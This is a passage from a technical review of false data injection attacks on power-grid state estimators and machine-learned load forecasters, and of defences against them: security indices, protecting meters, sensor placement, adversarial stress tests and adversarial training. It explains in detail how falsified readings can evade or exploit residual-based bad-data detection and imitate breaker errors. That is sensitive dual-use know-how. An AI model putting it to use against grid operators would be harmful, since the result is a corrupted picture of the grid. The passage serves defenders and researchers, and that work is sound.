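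The two studies aren't directly comparable, because the control-centre software gave every measurement the same weight, and Hoque and colleagues set their threshold from the simulated meter noise. But the result shows that an operator can't assume a nonlinear estimator will reject false data built on a linear model.

The last column is also useful to a defender. Contingency warnings, which come from simulating the loss of each line or generator, rose from 2 to 27 without a bad-data alarm. At 200 MW the estimator failed to converge, which operators would notice. But they might well attribute either sign to a stressed grid or a software problem, and a false warning could itself lead them to make an unnecessary correction.

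Teixeira and colleagues note that their attacker had considerable resources: a fairly detailed network model, knowledge of the available measurements, and access to several remote terminal units. An attacker with these resources could probably do more damage by other means than by falsifying readings.

### How far limited access protects

Liang, Sankar and Kosut (2015) showed in *Vulnerability Analysis and Consequences of False Data Injection Attack* that an exact attack on the AC estimator requires the voltages and angles of only a small area of the grid. Their attacker knows the topology of that area and can read and alter all of its measurements. The attacker estimates the area's state, changes some of the estimated voltages and angles inside it, and computes the readings that would match. The state at the edge of the area stays the same, so the readings outside it still fit.

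The area has to end at buses with loads, because the control centre already knows how much power should enter or leave a bus with no load, and a false value would stand out. At a load bus, the false readings look like customers using more or less electricity. The changes cancel out across the area, so this is a form of load redistribution.

Those false load changes are also a weakness of the attack. Liang and colleagues simulated 38 attack scenarios on an uncongested 24-bus grid, with an attacker who could alter every meter. When no bus's load could appear to change by more than 20%, none of the attacks changed the flow on the targeted line by more than 1%. With a 30% limit, 12 did. Checking whether each load is plausible can therefore restrict an attacker whom the residual test misses completely, provided the expected loads don't come from data the attacker has also falsified.

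A defender can combine these results with the map of alterable readings by deleting the rows of $H$ for the readings an attacker could alter from one device, then checking whether the remaining readings still determine every angle. If they don't, the attacker could send false values from that device without changing any residual. In the three-bus example, deleting $P_{12}$ and $P_{13}$ leaves one reading for two angles, so such an attack exists. If the remaining readings do determine every angle, no attack from that device can leave every residual unchanged in the linear model, though a small error could still keep the residual below the threshold.

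The check gives a yes or no for each device. The security index gives the smallest number of readings that an attacker must falsify together to alter a particular reading. This number helps in choosing which readings to protect.

### Attacks that set off the alarm on purpose

Some attackers may want an alarm, because of what the software or the operator does next.

A fourth meter could be added to the three-bus example to measure the generator at bus 1, which produces 0.3. If the attacker again raises $P_{12}$ and $P_{13}$ by 0.1 each, the flows leaving bus 1 add up to 0.5 and no longer match the generator reading. The test value is about 133, well above the threshold of 5.99 for two degrees of freedom, so the test detects an error. But the correct generator reading has the largest normalised residual, 11.5, while the two false readings have 8.2 each. Software that removes the reading with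 the largest residual will therefore discard the correct one. The remaining three readings then agree perfectly, and the generator's output is wrongly estimated as 0.5.

Power engineers knew long before this research that related errors can make a good measurement look like the worst one. Kim and colleagues used this to design an attack that makes the bad-data check remove readings the attacker never touched. An operator should therefore be suspicious when removing a reading clears an alarm but leaves few others to check the area. If the system kept displaying the removed reading and the reason for its removal, someone could at least notice that it came from a meter with no history of faults.

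False readings can also imitate a wrong breaker status. Breaker signals tell the control centre which lines are connected. They are sometimes wrong, which causes large residuals on readings at and around the affected line. Kundur explains in *Cyber Security of the Smart Grid* that part of the estimator's job is to recognise such errors and identify which breaker status is wrong. If an attacker can create the same pattern of residuals, the operator will introduce an error into a correct network model.

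For example, suppose the control centre of the three-bus grid now has genuine readings of the power at all three buses: 0.3 entering at bus 1, nothing at bus 2 and 0.3 leaving at bus 3. All three lines are in service. The attacker changes the flow readings to $P_{12} = 0.3$, $P_{13} = 0$ and $P_{23} = 0.3$, which is what the meters would show if line 1–3 were open and all the power went through bus 2.

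With the correct model, the test value is 1,200 against a threshold of 9.49. The estimated angles don't change, because the false changes cancel out in the least-squares solution. So far the attacker has caused only an alarm. The operator must decide whether three flow meters are wrong or one breaker signal is, and one wrong signal is the simpler explanation. After the operator removes line 1–3 from the model, all the readings fit, including the genuine ones at the buses. The alarm clears, which seems to confirm the correction. The control centre's model now shows line 1–2 carrying 30 MW when it carries 10 MW, and line 1–3 out of service when it carries 20 MW.

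*False Analog Data Injection Attack Towards Topology Errors* (Zhou, Cisneros-Saldana and Xie, 2018) demonstrates this kind of attack on a 14-bus grid. The attacker left the breaker signals alone and falsified only analogue readings (measured quantities such as power flows) to imitate an error in which the model shows the line between buses 3 and 4 in service when it is open. Although the attacker couldn't alter 25 of the 54 readings, the residuals were large around that line, as they would be for a real status error, and every estimated angle came within 0.01 degrees of the attacker's target. The study used the DC model and assumed that the attacker knew the system configuration and had very recent measurements, so it is evidence that the attack is feasible for a well-informed intruder, not that it would be easy.

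An attacker can also do the reverse and hide a real outage. *A Taxonomy of Data Attacks in Power Systems* (2020) classifies such attacks as topology falsification. The attacker sends a false line status together with altered power readings from both ends of the line. The readings must satisfy the circuit laws for the false topology, or bad-data detection will flag them.

In both cases the operator needs evidence about the switch that doesn't come from the suspect readings. Phase angles from PMUs are one source. According to the *Comprehensive Survey and Taxonomies of False Injection Attacks in Smart Grid* (2021), a line outage shifts the angles that PMUs report, which helps the operator detect it. In the three-bus example, the true angle at bus 3 is −0.2, but it would be −0.6 if line 1–3 were open. A PMU there could show whether the line is open, unless its data pass through a device the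 attacker also controls. Otherwise, someone at the substation can look at the breaker before the operator changes the model.

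## Choosing which measurements to protect and where to add sensors

Few operators can afford to secure every meter, so they have to choose which ones to prioritize. The security index can guide that choice by showing how many readings an attacker must falsify together to alter a particular one.

### The security index

In the DC model, a falsification leaves no residual if it has the form $Hc$. Hendrickx, Johansson and colleagues (2012), in *Efficient Computations of a Security Index for False Data Attacks*, therefore write the index of reading $k$ as

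$$\alpha_k = \min_{c}\ \lVert Hc\rVert_0 \quad \text{subject to} \quad (Hc)_k = 1$$

where $\lVert Hc\rVert_0$ is the number of readings that change. The condition ensures that reading $k$ is one of them. The value 1 is arbitrary, because multiplying $c$ by a number makes the changes larger or smaller without affecting more readings.

In the invented three-bus grid, every reading has an index of 2 when there are only the three flow meters. Adding a fourth meter, on the generator at bus 1, raises every index to 3.

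An index of 1 means that no other reading checks this one, so an attacker can set it to any value. A low index also means that a few ordinary sensor failures could leave the state undetermined. Sou, Sandberg and Johansson (2012), in *On the Exact Solution to a Smart Grid Cyber-Security Analysis Problem*, proved that the index of reading $k$ is the size of the smallest group of readings that includes $k$ and meets two conditions: losing the whole group would leave the state undetermined, and losing all of it except $k$ would not.

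Standard redundancy checks can miss weak points. In a five-reading example from Hendrickx and colleagues, the matrix engineers use to see how readings support one another identified only the reading with an index of 1. Two others looked well supported but had an index of only 2.

The index doesn't measure how much harm a falsified reading could do. A reading with an index of 2 might matter little to operations, while one with an index of 7 might determine whether a major line appears overloaded.

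### When the index is easy to compute

Suppose a utility measures the flow at both ends of every line and the power entering or leaving the grid at every bus (the injection). Hendrickx and colleagues proved that an attacker then can't do better than to divide the buses into two groups and shift every angle in one group by the same amount. Flows inside each group stay the same because they depend only on angle differences. The attacker has to falsify two flow readings for each line between the groups, and one injection reading for each bus at the end of such a line. The index of a flow reading is therefore

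$$\min\ \bigl(2 \times \text{lines between the groups} + \text{buses at their ends}\bigr)$$

over all divisions that separate the two ends of its line. An injection reading has the lowest index found among the lines that meet at its bus.

For a bus connected by a single line, this gives 2 + 2 = 4, the same four meters that Liu, Ning and Reiter found. In a fully measured version of the three-bus grid, separating any bus from the other two cuts two lines and involves all three buses, so the attacker needs 7 of the 9 readings.

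Finding the set of lines with the lowest total weight that separates two points is called a minimum-cut problem. Fast algorithms for it have existed for decades, but they assign weights only to lines, not to buses. Hendrickx and colleagues solved this by replacing each bus with three linked nodes, so that the algorithm counts its injection meter once, however many of its lines are cut. Computing every index took 0.18 seconds for the 118-bus test grid and 29 seconds for a Polish grid with 2,383 buses.

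The same method can count substations instead of meters. If each bus is a separate substation and an intruder there can alter all its readings, the lines count as zero and each bus at the end of a cut line counts as one. Attacking a bus with a single line then takes two break-ins instead of four falsified readings, which better reflects the work an attacker would have to do.

### Why missing meters make it hard

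When some meters are missing, dividing the buses into two groups may no longer give the attack that requires the least tampering. The attacker can choose intermediate angles at some buses so that the changes in flow into a metered bus cancel out, leaving its injection reading correct. If the lines involved have no meters, changing their flows requires no tampering.

Finding the best combination of angles is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can solve every large case quickly. Hendrickx and colleagues proved this by translating a logic puzzle already known to be NP-hard into a power grid. The puzzle is to decide whether yes-or-no variables, listed in groups of three, can be set so that exactly one in each group is "yes". In their grid, an attack with a certain minimum number of readings exists only if the puzzle has a solution.

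The two-group calculation also works on a partly measured grid, but any error makes the index too high, so the grid looks safer than it is. Hendrickx and colleagues tested it on the 118-bus grid with meters for about half the flows and injections, chosen at random. It took 0.17 seconds but overestimated some indices compared with the reference method, an integer program that took 118 seconds. That is short for a planning study, so a defender should use the integer program wherever it finishes.

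The security index is still easy to compute for some incomplete meter layouts. Sou and colleagues showed that ordinary linear programming gives the exact index if a grid has flow meters but no injection meters. In the 118-bus and 300-bus test grids and two Polish grids, each with one flow meter on every line, they found many readings with an index of only 1 or 2. *Security Index from Input/Output Data* (2025) describes versions of the index that need only the structure of the system, so a utility with unreliable line data can use them.

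### How many trusted readings are enough

Suppose the operator of the three-bus grid secures the generator meter at bus 1. When the attacker raises the $P_{12}$ and $P_{13}$ readings by 0.1 each, the generator meter still shows 0.3, so the test value is again about 133, above the threshold of 5.99. The software would still discard the generator reading by default, but the operator now knows that this reading has not been falsified and can override the software.

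One trusted reading doesn't stop every attack. The attacker can raise $P_{12}$ by 0.1, lower $P_{13}$ by 0.1 and lower $P_{23}$ by 0.2. The flows leaving bus 1 still add up to 0.3 and the readings around the loop still agree, so the test value is zero. The control centre sees the 30 MW load at bus 2 when it is really at bus 3.

If the operator also secures the meter for $P_{23}$, any falsification leaves a residual. The generator reading fixes the sum of the two unknown angles and $P_{23}$ fixes their difference, so the two readings determine both angles.

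Bi and Zhang (2013) proved in *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* that trusted readings rule out every falsification that leaves no residual if and only if they determine the whole state by themselves. If two different states would produce the same trusted readings, an attacker can make one look like the other by falsifying only the remaining readings. If only one state fits the trusted readings, any false state will contradict at least one of them.

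A grid with $N$ buses has $N-1$ unknown angles, so the operator must protect at least $N-1$ independent readings, however many meters the grid has. Two protected meters at opposite ends of one line count as one reading, because they measure the same flow in the DC model.

In *Graph-Theoretic Framework for Unified Analysis of Observability and Data Injection Attacks*, Sanjab, Saad and Başar (2018) applied this to a 14-bus grid with 6 flow and 11 injection readings. They had to protect 13 of the 17 readings to rule out every falsification that adds nothing to the residuals. They expect that protecting so many readings on a large grid would exceed any practical budget.

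Making attacks harder requires protecting far fewer readings than ruling them out. The smallest residual-free falsification in that grid needs two readings, and protecting three readings rules out all attacks of that size. An attacker could falsify any two of the injection readings at buses 6, 9 and 11, so the operator has to protect two of those three. The other vulnerable pair is the injection at bus 7 and the flow on one line, and the operator needs to protect only one of them. An attacker must then falsify at least three readings, though someone inside a substation may easily have access to that many.

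An operator can also protect only the most important angles. Each one needs a chain of trusted readings leading back to the reference bus, where the angle is zero by definition. Bi and Zhang calculated the number of trusted readings for randomly chosen buses in a 57-bus grid with 50 flow and 30 injection meters:

| Angles to protect | Trusted readings needed, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8 |
| 4 | 18.2 |
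| 9 | 25.4 |
| 19 | 34.6 |
| 49 | 51.8 |
| All 56 | 56 |

The first angle is expensive to protect because the operator must secure a whole chain of measurements for it. Later angles can branch off from chains the operator has already secured.

These results use the DC model. Bi and Zhang show that the method still works with the AC equations if the attacker changes only phase angles. If the attacker also falsifies voltage magnitudes, the operator may need to protect a different set of readings. Trusted readings also don't rule out errors small enough to stay below the test threshold.

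### Secured PMUs, and what happens when one loses protection

A secured PMU measures the angle at its bus directly, so it can replace a long chain of secured meters between that bus and the reference bus. Bi and Zhang treat it as a trusted flow meter on an imaginary line between the two buses. In their seven-bus example, a secured PMU at bus 5 and a secured flow meter between buses 5 and 7 are enough to protect the angle at bus 7.

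By the same rule, if the PMU loses its protection, bus 7 becomes vulnerable even though its flow meter is still secure, unless other trusted readings connect it to the reference bus. The PMU at the reference bus is especially important because the system measures all other PMU angles against it.

To prepare for such a loss, the operator needs spare trusted readings. *Sparsity in control problems* (2026) describes a useful standard called $s$-sparse observability: the remaining sensors must still determine the state after the removal of any $s$ of them. Applied to trusted sensors only, it tells the operator whether the protection would survive $s$ compromises. In the three-bus grid, a secured generator meter and secured PMUs at buses 2 and 3 meet the standard for $s = 1$, because any two of the three readings determine both angles. (This assumes that the reference angle remains trustworthy.)

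Identifying which readings are false takes more redundancy. To identify up to $s$ falsified sensors, the system must still be able to determine the state after losing any $2s$ sensors. The three-bus grid with four ordinary meters can lose any two, so it has enough redundancy to identify one false reading but not two. This is why two coordinated false readings could make the generator meter look like the faulty one.

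PMUs that share a concentrator or a maintenance password can lose protection together, so the operator should test the loss of all of them at once.

### Adding sensors and training a detector together

Most research on sensor placement looks for the fewest sensors that determine the state, a goal known as observability. This standard works well for trusted sensors but poorly for unprotected ones. If a grid has exactly as many readings as unknown angles, every reading has an index of 1, because there are no spare readings to check it against.

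In *Joint Sensor Deployment and Physics-Informed Graph Transformer for Smart Grid Attack Detection*, Elnour, Saleh and colleagues (2026) chose sensor sites for their effect on attack detection. Their seven test systems had 14 to 200 buses and were already observable through existing meters. They searched for layouts with few additional sensors using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the better candidates, and trained a detector on each candidate layout.

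The search had three placement constraints. The buses with new sensors should form a connected network, so that the detector can combine information from neighbouring sites. Every bus should have a sensor at the bus or next to it, with more weight given to important buses. Every bus should also have at least two sensors within that distance, in case one fails.

The algorithm accepted the smallest violation it could find when no candidate met all three constraints. The 14-bus layout has new sensors at buses 4, 5, 10 and 13. These buses don't form a connected network, and bus 8 has no new sensor at or next to it. An operator using this method should check the final layout against the constraints.

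Elnour and colleagues then simulated random sensor failures affecting up to 30% of the number of buses. They compared their layouts with those from a method by Yildiz and Abur, which places a small number of PMUs to help diagnose events such as line outages. The percentages below are the detector's average accuracy across the failure levels.

| Test system | Joint method | Yildiz and Abur | Existing meters only |
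|---|---|---|---|
| 14-bus | 4 sensors, 79.9% | 1 sensor, 76.6% | 74.9% |
| 39-bus | 11 sensors, 76.9% | 6 sensors, 76.7% | 74.9% |
| 57-bus | 17 sensors, 69.4% | 2 sensors, 69.1% | 66.6% |

On the 57-bus system, adding 15 more sensors raised accuracy by 0.3 percentage points. The joint method did better on the 200-bus system, with 80.0% against 75.8%. When no sensors failed, adding its new sensors improved detection on some systems, but on the 14-bus and 39-bus systems detection was slightly worse than with the existing meters alone. The failures were also random, whereas an attacker would choose which sensors to disable, or would keep them running and falsify their readings.

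The improvement in state estimation was much larger. The average error fell by 61% to 94% for voltage magnitudes and by 77% to 98% for angles, apparently compared with the existing meters. Elnour and colleagues don't compare these reductions with those from a layout chosen for observability alone, so it isn't clear how much came from the choice of sites. Accurate sensors at nearly a third of the buses would probably help a good deal in any sensible layout. If the new sensors are unprotected, the more accurate estimate isn't necessarily harder to falsify.

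### Choosing on a limited budget

An operator who can't afford $N-1$ trusted readings should start with the angles that would do the most harm if they were wrong, such as those at either end of a heavily loaded line, and then find the cheapest chain of readings that connects them to the reference bus. Finding the best chain is NP-hard in general, but Bi and Zhang's approximate method took about half a second on a 118-bus grid, compared with about five minutes for the exact method. On the 57-bus grid, the approximate method needed about one more meter than the best solution.

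The operator can extend these chains as more money becomes available. The final number of trusted readings is still $N-1$ if the operator starts with the most important angles. The order matters even if the operator can afford to protect everything. Bi and Zhang (2016), in *Graph-based Cyber Security Analysis of State Estimation in Smart Power Grid*, point out that installation takes a long time, and securing meters in a random order can leave many angles exposed until the work is finished.

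Operators should estimate cost by site rather than by reading, because authenticating all the data from one substation may cost little more than authenticating one reading and could protect several links in a chain. After each upgrade, the operator can recalculate the security index with trusted readings held fixed, a condition that Sou and colleagues include in their version. If the calculation has no solution for a reading, an attacker can no longer falsify it without leaving a residual.

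The choice of which meters to protect also depends on their type. In *Sparsity and Coordination Constraints on Stealth Data Injection Attacks*, Ye (2023) used a measure that weighs disruption against the chance of detection, and found injection readings far more vulnerable than flow readings on IEEE test systems. Injection meters are not necessarily the best ones to secure first, however, because a trusted flow reading links just two buses, while a trusted injection reading involves the angles of all the neighbouring buses. The operator may have to protect those as well before the injection reading is much use.

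New sensors make the most sense where the existing meters can't form a chain, or where one secured PMU would cost less than securing many old meters. Elnour and colleagues leave differences in installation cost to future work, so an operator would have to add local prices before using their method. For most operators with little to spend, securing a few well-chosen existing readings is probably a better first step than adding many unprotected sensors.

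## Testing how far false readings move a learned predictor

A defender can work out from a conventional state estimator's equations which falsifications leave no residual. A learned predictor such as an LSTM depends on too many values learned from data to be analysed this way, so the defender has to find its weak points by experiment, falsifying some genuine inputs as harmfully as possible and measuring how far the prediction moves.

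### How the stress test works

The defender starts by setting two limits: the share of readings that can change, and the largest change to any one of them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, combine them in a test of six pretrained forecasters. For an input of $n$ readings and a vector $r$ of false changes, the limits are

$$\lVert r\rVert_0 \le qn \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert r\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

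where $\lVert r\rVert_0$ is the number of readings changed, $q$ the permitted share, and $\lVert r\rVert_\infty$ the largest single change.

A computer then searches within these limits for the $r$ that moves the forecast $f(x+r)$ furthest from the honest forecast $f(x)$. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2024) points out that an attacker has to measure the damage against the honest forecast because the actual future load isn't known yet. A defender who tests on old data can also measure the error against the actual load.

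For comparison, the defender adds random noise of the same size to the same number of readings. If the noise does almost as much damage as the false readings found by the search, the model is sensitive to poor data in general. If the false readings do far more damage, ordinary tests with noisy data won't reveal the danger. The defender should repeat the comparison for many hours and several limits, because a single result doesn't show where the forecast starts to fail.

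The map of alterable readings gives the most realistic limit on which readings can change, for example all the meters behind two concentrators. The maximum size of the change is harder to choose. In a test on electricity price forecasts, *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (2026) capped the attacker's changes to the inputs at 10%, because larger ones were easy to see on a graph. This cap is a rough guide at best, since a utility's own checks may be much better or worse at detecting changes than a person looking at a graph.

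A non-exhaustive search gives only a lower bound on the worst-case damage. For some small networks, a defender can find the true worst case. Xu and Teng (2023), in *Availability Adversarial Attack and Countermeasures for Deep Learning-based Load Forecasting*, did this for a piecewise-linear network with three small hidden layers by rewriting it as an integer program, which a solver can search exhaustively. Finding the most damaging inputs to block took about 50 milliseconds per forecast. An LSTM isn't piecewise linear, so the method doesn't apply to it directly.

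### A forecaster that can be checked by hand

A hypothetical forecaster predicts the next hour's load by adding up the latest readings from 109 meters. Each meter shows 10 kW, so the forecast is 1,090 kW. An attacker who can change 32 of the readings by up to 20% shifts the forecast most by changing them all by the full 20% in the same direction. That moves the forecast by 32 × 2 = 64 kW, or 5.9%.

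Random noise moves the forecast much less. If each of the 32 readings goes up or down by 2 kW at random, most of the changes cancel out and the forecast typically moves by about $2\sqrt{32}$, or 11 kW. The worst case is nearly six times larger, and the gap widens as the number of meters grows.

A linear forecaster multiplies each reading $x_i$ by a fixed weight $w_i$. If the attacker can change $k$ readings by a share $D$, the largest possible shift in the forecast is $D$ times the sum of the $k$ largest values of $|w_i x_i|$. The 5.9% limit therefore applies only when every weight is 1. A forecaster that extrapolates a trend might double the latest total and subtract the previous one. The same attacker could move its forecast by 128 + 64 = 192 kW, or 17.6%, by raising the latest readings and lowering the earlier ones.

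The weights in a linear model show which readings matter most, and the gradient serves the same purpose in a neural network. It measures how much the forecast would change for a small change in each reading, and software can calculate it for all the readings at once. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) uses the gradient as a diagnostic tool to find the few hours and locations where a load forecast is most sensitive, and changes only the readings from those.

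But a nonlinear model's gradient holds only near the input where the software calculated it. Suppose the invented forecaster has also learned that a high load usually means a peak is coming, so it adds up to 100 kW as the total rises from 1,110 to 1,120 kW. The gradient at the honest total of 1,090 kW is the same as before, but the attacker's 64 kW raises the total to 1,154 kW and triggers the extra 100 kW, so the forecast moves by 164 kW, or 15%. The readings that most affect the forecast can also change as the inputs change. Most searches therefore take many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each one.

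### The Vanderbilt experiment

Zhou and colleagues ran this kind of test in 2019 on their LSTM load forecaster, which they had trained on summer data from a simulated feeder (a line that supplies one area). Their attacker had the same limits as the attacker in the invented example.

They measured mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between forecast and actual load. The last column below shows the square root of this error compared with the error on unfalsified data.

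| Attack | Mean squared error | Typical error relative to honest data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1255 | 1 |
| One step | 0.5375 | 2.1 times |
| Many steps, largest deviation | 0.7801 | 2.5 times |
| Many steps, pushing the forecast down | 0.4785 | 2.0 times |
| Many steps, pushing the forecast up | 1.025 | 2.9 times |

An anomaly detector running alongside the forecaster made little difference to these figures.

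Pushing the forecast up did more damage than searching for the largest deviation in either direction. The general search may have stopped well short of the worst case. The model may also have already tended to forecast too high, in which case an upward push would add to its error and a downward one would partly correct it.

A bigger problem is that Zhou and colleagues give the squared error in megavolt-amperes (MVA), a unit of load, when it should be in MVA squared. If the reported values are actually in MVA squared, the typical error on unfalsified data is about 0.35 MVA. The load in their example graph stays below about 1.2 MVA, so the forecaster would be poor even without an attack.

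The errors under attack are even harder to explain if they are in MVA. Raising the typical error from 0.35 to 1.01 MVA would require shifting the forecast by at least 0.66 MVA. But changing the 32 meters' readings by 20% would alter the total by only 0.24 MVA, even if those meters carried the entire 1.2 MVA load. Either the LSTM greatly amplified the false readings or the error isn't in MVA. Zhou and colleagues' software can normalise (rescale) the data, so they may have calculated the error on rescaled loads.

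If so, the ratios in the table still hold, but they can't be converted into megawatts, and the forecaster's accuracy on unfalsified data is in doubt. The study also doesn't report the forecast error under random noise, although it used noise of the same size to test the detector. It provides good evidence that an attacker with partial access can make a learned forecast substantially worse, but it isn't a good source for how much worse a well-built forecast would get.

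### Learned state estimators

Transmission operators can mostly keep using conventional estimators, but distribution grids often have too few sensors for them. A learned estimator fills the gaps using patterns in past data. *Learning a Generalized Model for Substation Level Voltage Estimation in Distribution Networks* (Za'ter and Hodge, 2025) reports one that stays accurate when as few as 1% of the possible points are measured. With so few measurements, there are few others to check a false one against.

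In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based State Estimation in Power Distribution Systems*, Afrin and Ardakanian (2023) attacked three learned estimators on a simulated 33-bus distribution grid. The attacker could read and alter all 210 inputs but knew nothing about the model, so they trained a substitute on recorded measurements and state estimates, calculated false readings that would mislead it, and used those readings against the real estimator. To get past the residual test, the attacker did not alter readings that normally vary little.

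The table shows the range of results for different substitute models. The last two columns show how often the estimate correctly indicated whether a voltage was outside its permitted range.

| Estimator | Error, honest data | Error, attacked | Correct on voltage limits, honest data | Correct on voltage limits, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of deep networks | 0.00003 | 0.22–0.70 | 99.99% | 36–71% |
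| Convolutional network | 0.003 | 0.04–0.05 | 97.16% | 71–75% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.0008 | 0.09–0.23 | 99.49% | 31–72% |

The ensemble was about 100 times more accurate than the convolutional network on unfalsified data, but its error under attack was several times larger. A utility that chose an estimator by its ordinary test results would have picked the one with the largest error under attack. About 75% of the voltages were within limits, so always answering "within limits" would have beaten every result in the last column, though the best one only narrowly.

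At least 95% of the falsified samples passed the residual test, but the test was unusually lenient because it compared each residual with how much that reading varied over a day, which is usually far more than the sensor's error. The attacker also had access to every measurement. The damage would probably be smaller with a stricter test and an attacker who had access to only some of the measurements. Afrin's thesis, *On Adversarial Robustness of Data-Driven State Estimation Techniques* (2023), adds an attack that pushes the estimates in a chosen direction, which could do more harm with the same size of change.

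Tests with random errors can be much more reassuring. *Power System Robust State Estimation As a Layer* (2025) raised the share of grossly wrong measurements from 15% to 30% and found that its learned estimators got only slightly worse. This is useful evidence about broken sensors, but it doesn't show what would happen if someone chose the errors to do harm.

Falas, Asprou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Without Adversarial Training*, used a tougher test on a 118-bus grid. Their estimator is a physics-informed neural network, whose training penalises estimates that violate the power-flow equations. During training, it also learns how much weight to give the physics and the data. The attacker falsified readings across a connected area of the grid, keeping them close to physically consistent and the power crossing the area's boundary almost unchanged. Although the estimator was trained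 without falsified data, its average error was 55% lower than that of a version with fixed weights.

The lower error should be read with caution for two reasons. First, Falas and colleagues chose the false data to distort the grid's apparent state as much as possible. They did not target weaknesses in the neural network, which an attacker who knew the network could also do. Second, the estimator's only inputs are the power entering or leaving each bus, and a consistent set of false values describes a state the grid could really be in. An estimator that followed the physics perfectly would report that false state, so the lower error needs some other explanation. The network may have learned which states are normal, for example, and that could become a drawback when the grid really is in an unusual state.

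### Newer forecasters

The six pretrained models in Zhang and colleagues' test vary enormously. On a dataset of electricity use, false readings raised their forecast errors by these multiples of the honest error, averaged over several limits:

| Model | Search using gradients | Search using only the model's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 27.25 | 1.45 |
| Moirai | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| TimeMoE | 0.19 | 0.37 |
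| UniTS | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| TabPFN-TS | – | 0.53 |
| Chronos | – | 0.05 |

A value of 0.31 means the error rose by 31%. The gradient search made TimesFM's error about 28 times as large, but it raised the errors of the other three models it could attack by less than a third. Zhang and colleagues suggest that UniTS benefits from its training on several kinds of task, though they didn't test this separately.

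The figures are better for comparing models than for predicting a utility's losses. Zhang and colleagues scale the maximum change by each series' variance, which is in squared units, so the limits aren't percentages of load. A defender who repeats the test should set the limits in kilowatts or as a percentage of load.

The most recent readings had the most influence on the forecast. Longer histories made forecasts more accurate on unaltered data but more vulnerable to attack. Going from 128 to 512 readings increased the error under attack more than sevenfold, but half the readings were false in both cases, so the attacker changed 256 readings in the longer history instead of 64. Larger models were generally easier to attack with gradients, but size made no consistent difference when the attacker saw only the outputs.

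Shi and colleagues attacked TimesFM and TimeLLM without using gradients. On two of their three datasets, the false inputs differed from the true ones by more than the true inputs themselves varied. In relative terms, the forecasts changed less than the inputs did. On the third dataset, some relative errors reach the hundreds of thousands, probably because the measure divides by the variation in the data and some customers' load barely varies. These results show that false inputs change the models' forecasts, but not that small falsifications are enough to mislead them.

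Transformers used for other grid predictions are vulnerable too. *QSTAformer* (2025) describes one that predicts whether voltages will remain stable in the short term. Its accuracy fell steadily as the false changes to the readings grew, and one attack that used partial knowledge of the model reduced it to about 20%.

State-space models, another recent design, multiply an internal state by the same matrix at every time step, which makes it possible to analyse how an error grows. For illustration, an error multiplied by 1.05 at each step grows about 60-fold over 84 steps, while one multiplied by 0.95 shrinks to about 1% of its original size. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, derive limits on the forecast error for a simplified version of the Spacetime model. These limits can grow exponentially with the length of the history or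 the forecast if the corresponding matrices amplify errors. A defender can check the trained model's matrices for this before running any attacks.

### What an attacker can do without the model

An attacker with white-box access knows the model's internal values and can calculate its gradient directly. An attacker with query-only access can only submit inputs and see the forecasts, but can still estimate the gradient by changing one reading at a time and noting how the forecast changes. For the Vanderbilt forecaster's 2,616 meter readings, this would take at least 2,617 queries per step, though other methods need fewer.

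Query-only attacks can be nearly as effective as white-box attacks. Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, found that estimated gradients did about as much damage as exact ones when the attacker falsified temperatures. *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (2019) reports the same for forecasts of Swiss load. In Afrin and Ardakanian's tests, white-box access raised the ensemble's error to 1.02, compared with 0.70 for the best substitute model. But two of the substitutes caused more mistakes about voltage limits than white-box access did, because a larger error doesn't always move the predicted voltage across a limit.

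The gradient search is sometimes weaker than the query-only search. It raised TimeMoE's error by 19%, while the query-only search raised it by 37%. TimeMoE sends each input through only some of its parts, which Zhang and colleagues think disrupts the gradient. A defender who ran only the gradient search would have underestimated the possible rise in error by about half.

Anand and Pappas found a simpler attack that scales the whole input up or down just enough to stay below the alarm threshold. On a road-traffic dataset, it produced an error of 0.26, compared with 0.07 for their gradient search. The scaling attack needs no access to the model, but it uses the actual values the model is meant to forecast, which a real attacker could only guess. For a defender, the result is mainly a warning that a badly tuned search can make a forecaster look safe.

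A utility shouldn't count on keeping its model secret, and assuming white-box access in a test does the defender no harm. It is sensible to run several searches, with and without gradients, and report the worst result. Tree ensembles such as XGBoost need gradient-free searches. Most of the published tests use neural networks, so there is much less evidence about the tree-based forecasters that ERCOT uses and PJM found most accurate.

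### Training on falsified inputs

Adversarial training builds the search into the training process. Ordinary training chooses the model's internal values $\theta$ to make its errors small on honest data. Adversarial training looks for

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{r}\ \bigl(y - f_\theta(x+r)\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

where $y$ is the actual load, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training data, and $r$ has to stay within the chosen limits. In practice, the software finds damaging inputs for the current model, trains the model to give the right answer anyway, and repeats. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling Cyberattack-Resilient Load Forecasting through Adversarial Machine Learning*, already described this as a balance between resisting attacks and staying accurate when there are none.

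Xu and Teng tested adversarial training on four years of load data from a city. Their attacker blocked inputs instead of altering them, and the operator filled the gaps with zeros or average values. Adversarial training generally cut the effect of the attack by more than half, but it raised the average error on unattacked test data from 6.07% to 6.95% when the model trained with zeros and to 6.88% when it trained with averages.

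An increase of less than one percentage point makes the error about 14% larger every day, whether or not anyone attacks. XGBoost cut PJM's error by 20% to 31%, so a utility could lose much of the benefit of a better model to this increase. The loss of accuracy can also be smaller than in Xu and Teng's study. For *QSTAformer*, adversarial training reduced accuracy by no more than 5% and kept it at 95% or above.

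Anand and Pappas found that adversarial training could improve accuracy on honest data. Their forecaster predicts one customer's electricity use over the next 12 hours, and its average error fell from 48.2 to 46.4 kW. They suggest the extra training reduced overfitting, in which a model learns accidental details of its training data. They don't give the original model's error under attack for this customer, so the benefit against an attacker is unclear.

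Their results on other data are more informative:

| Dataset | Honest error, before → after training | Attacked error, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
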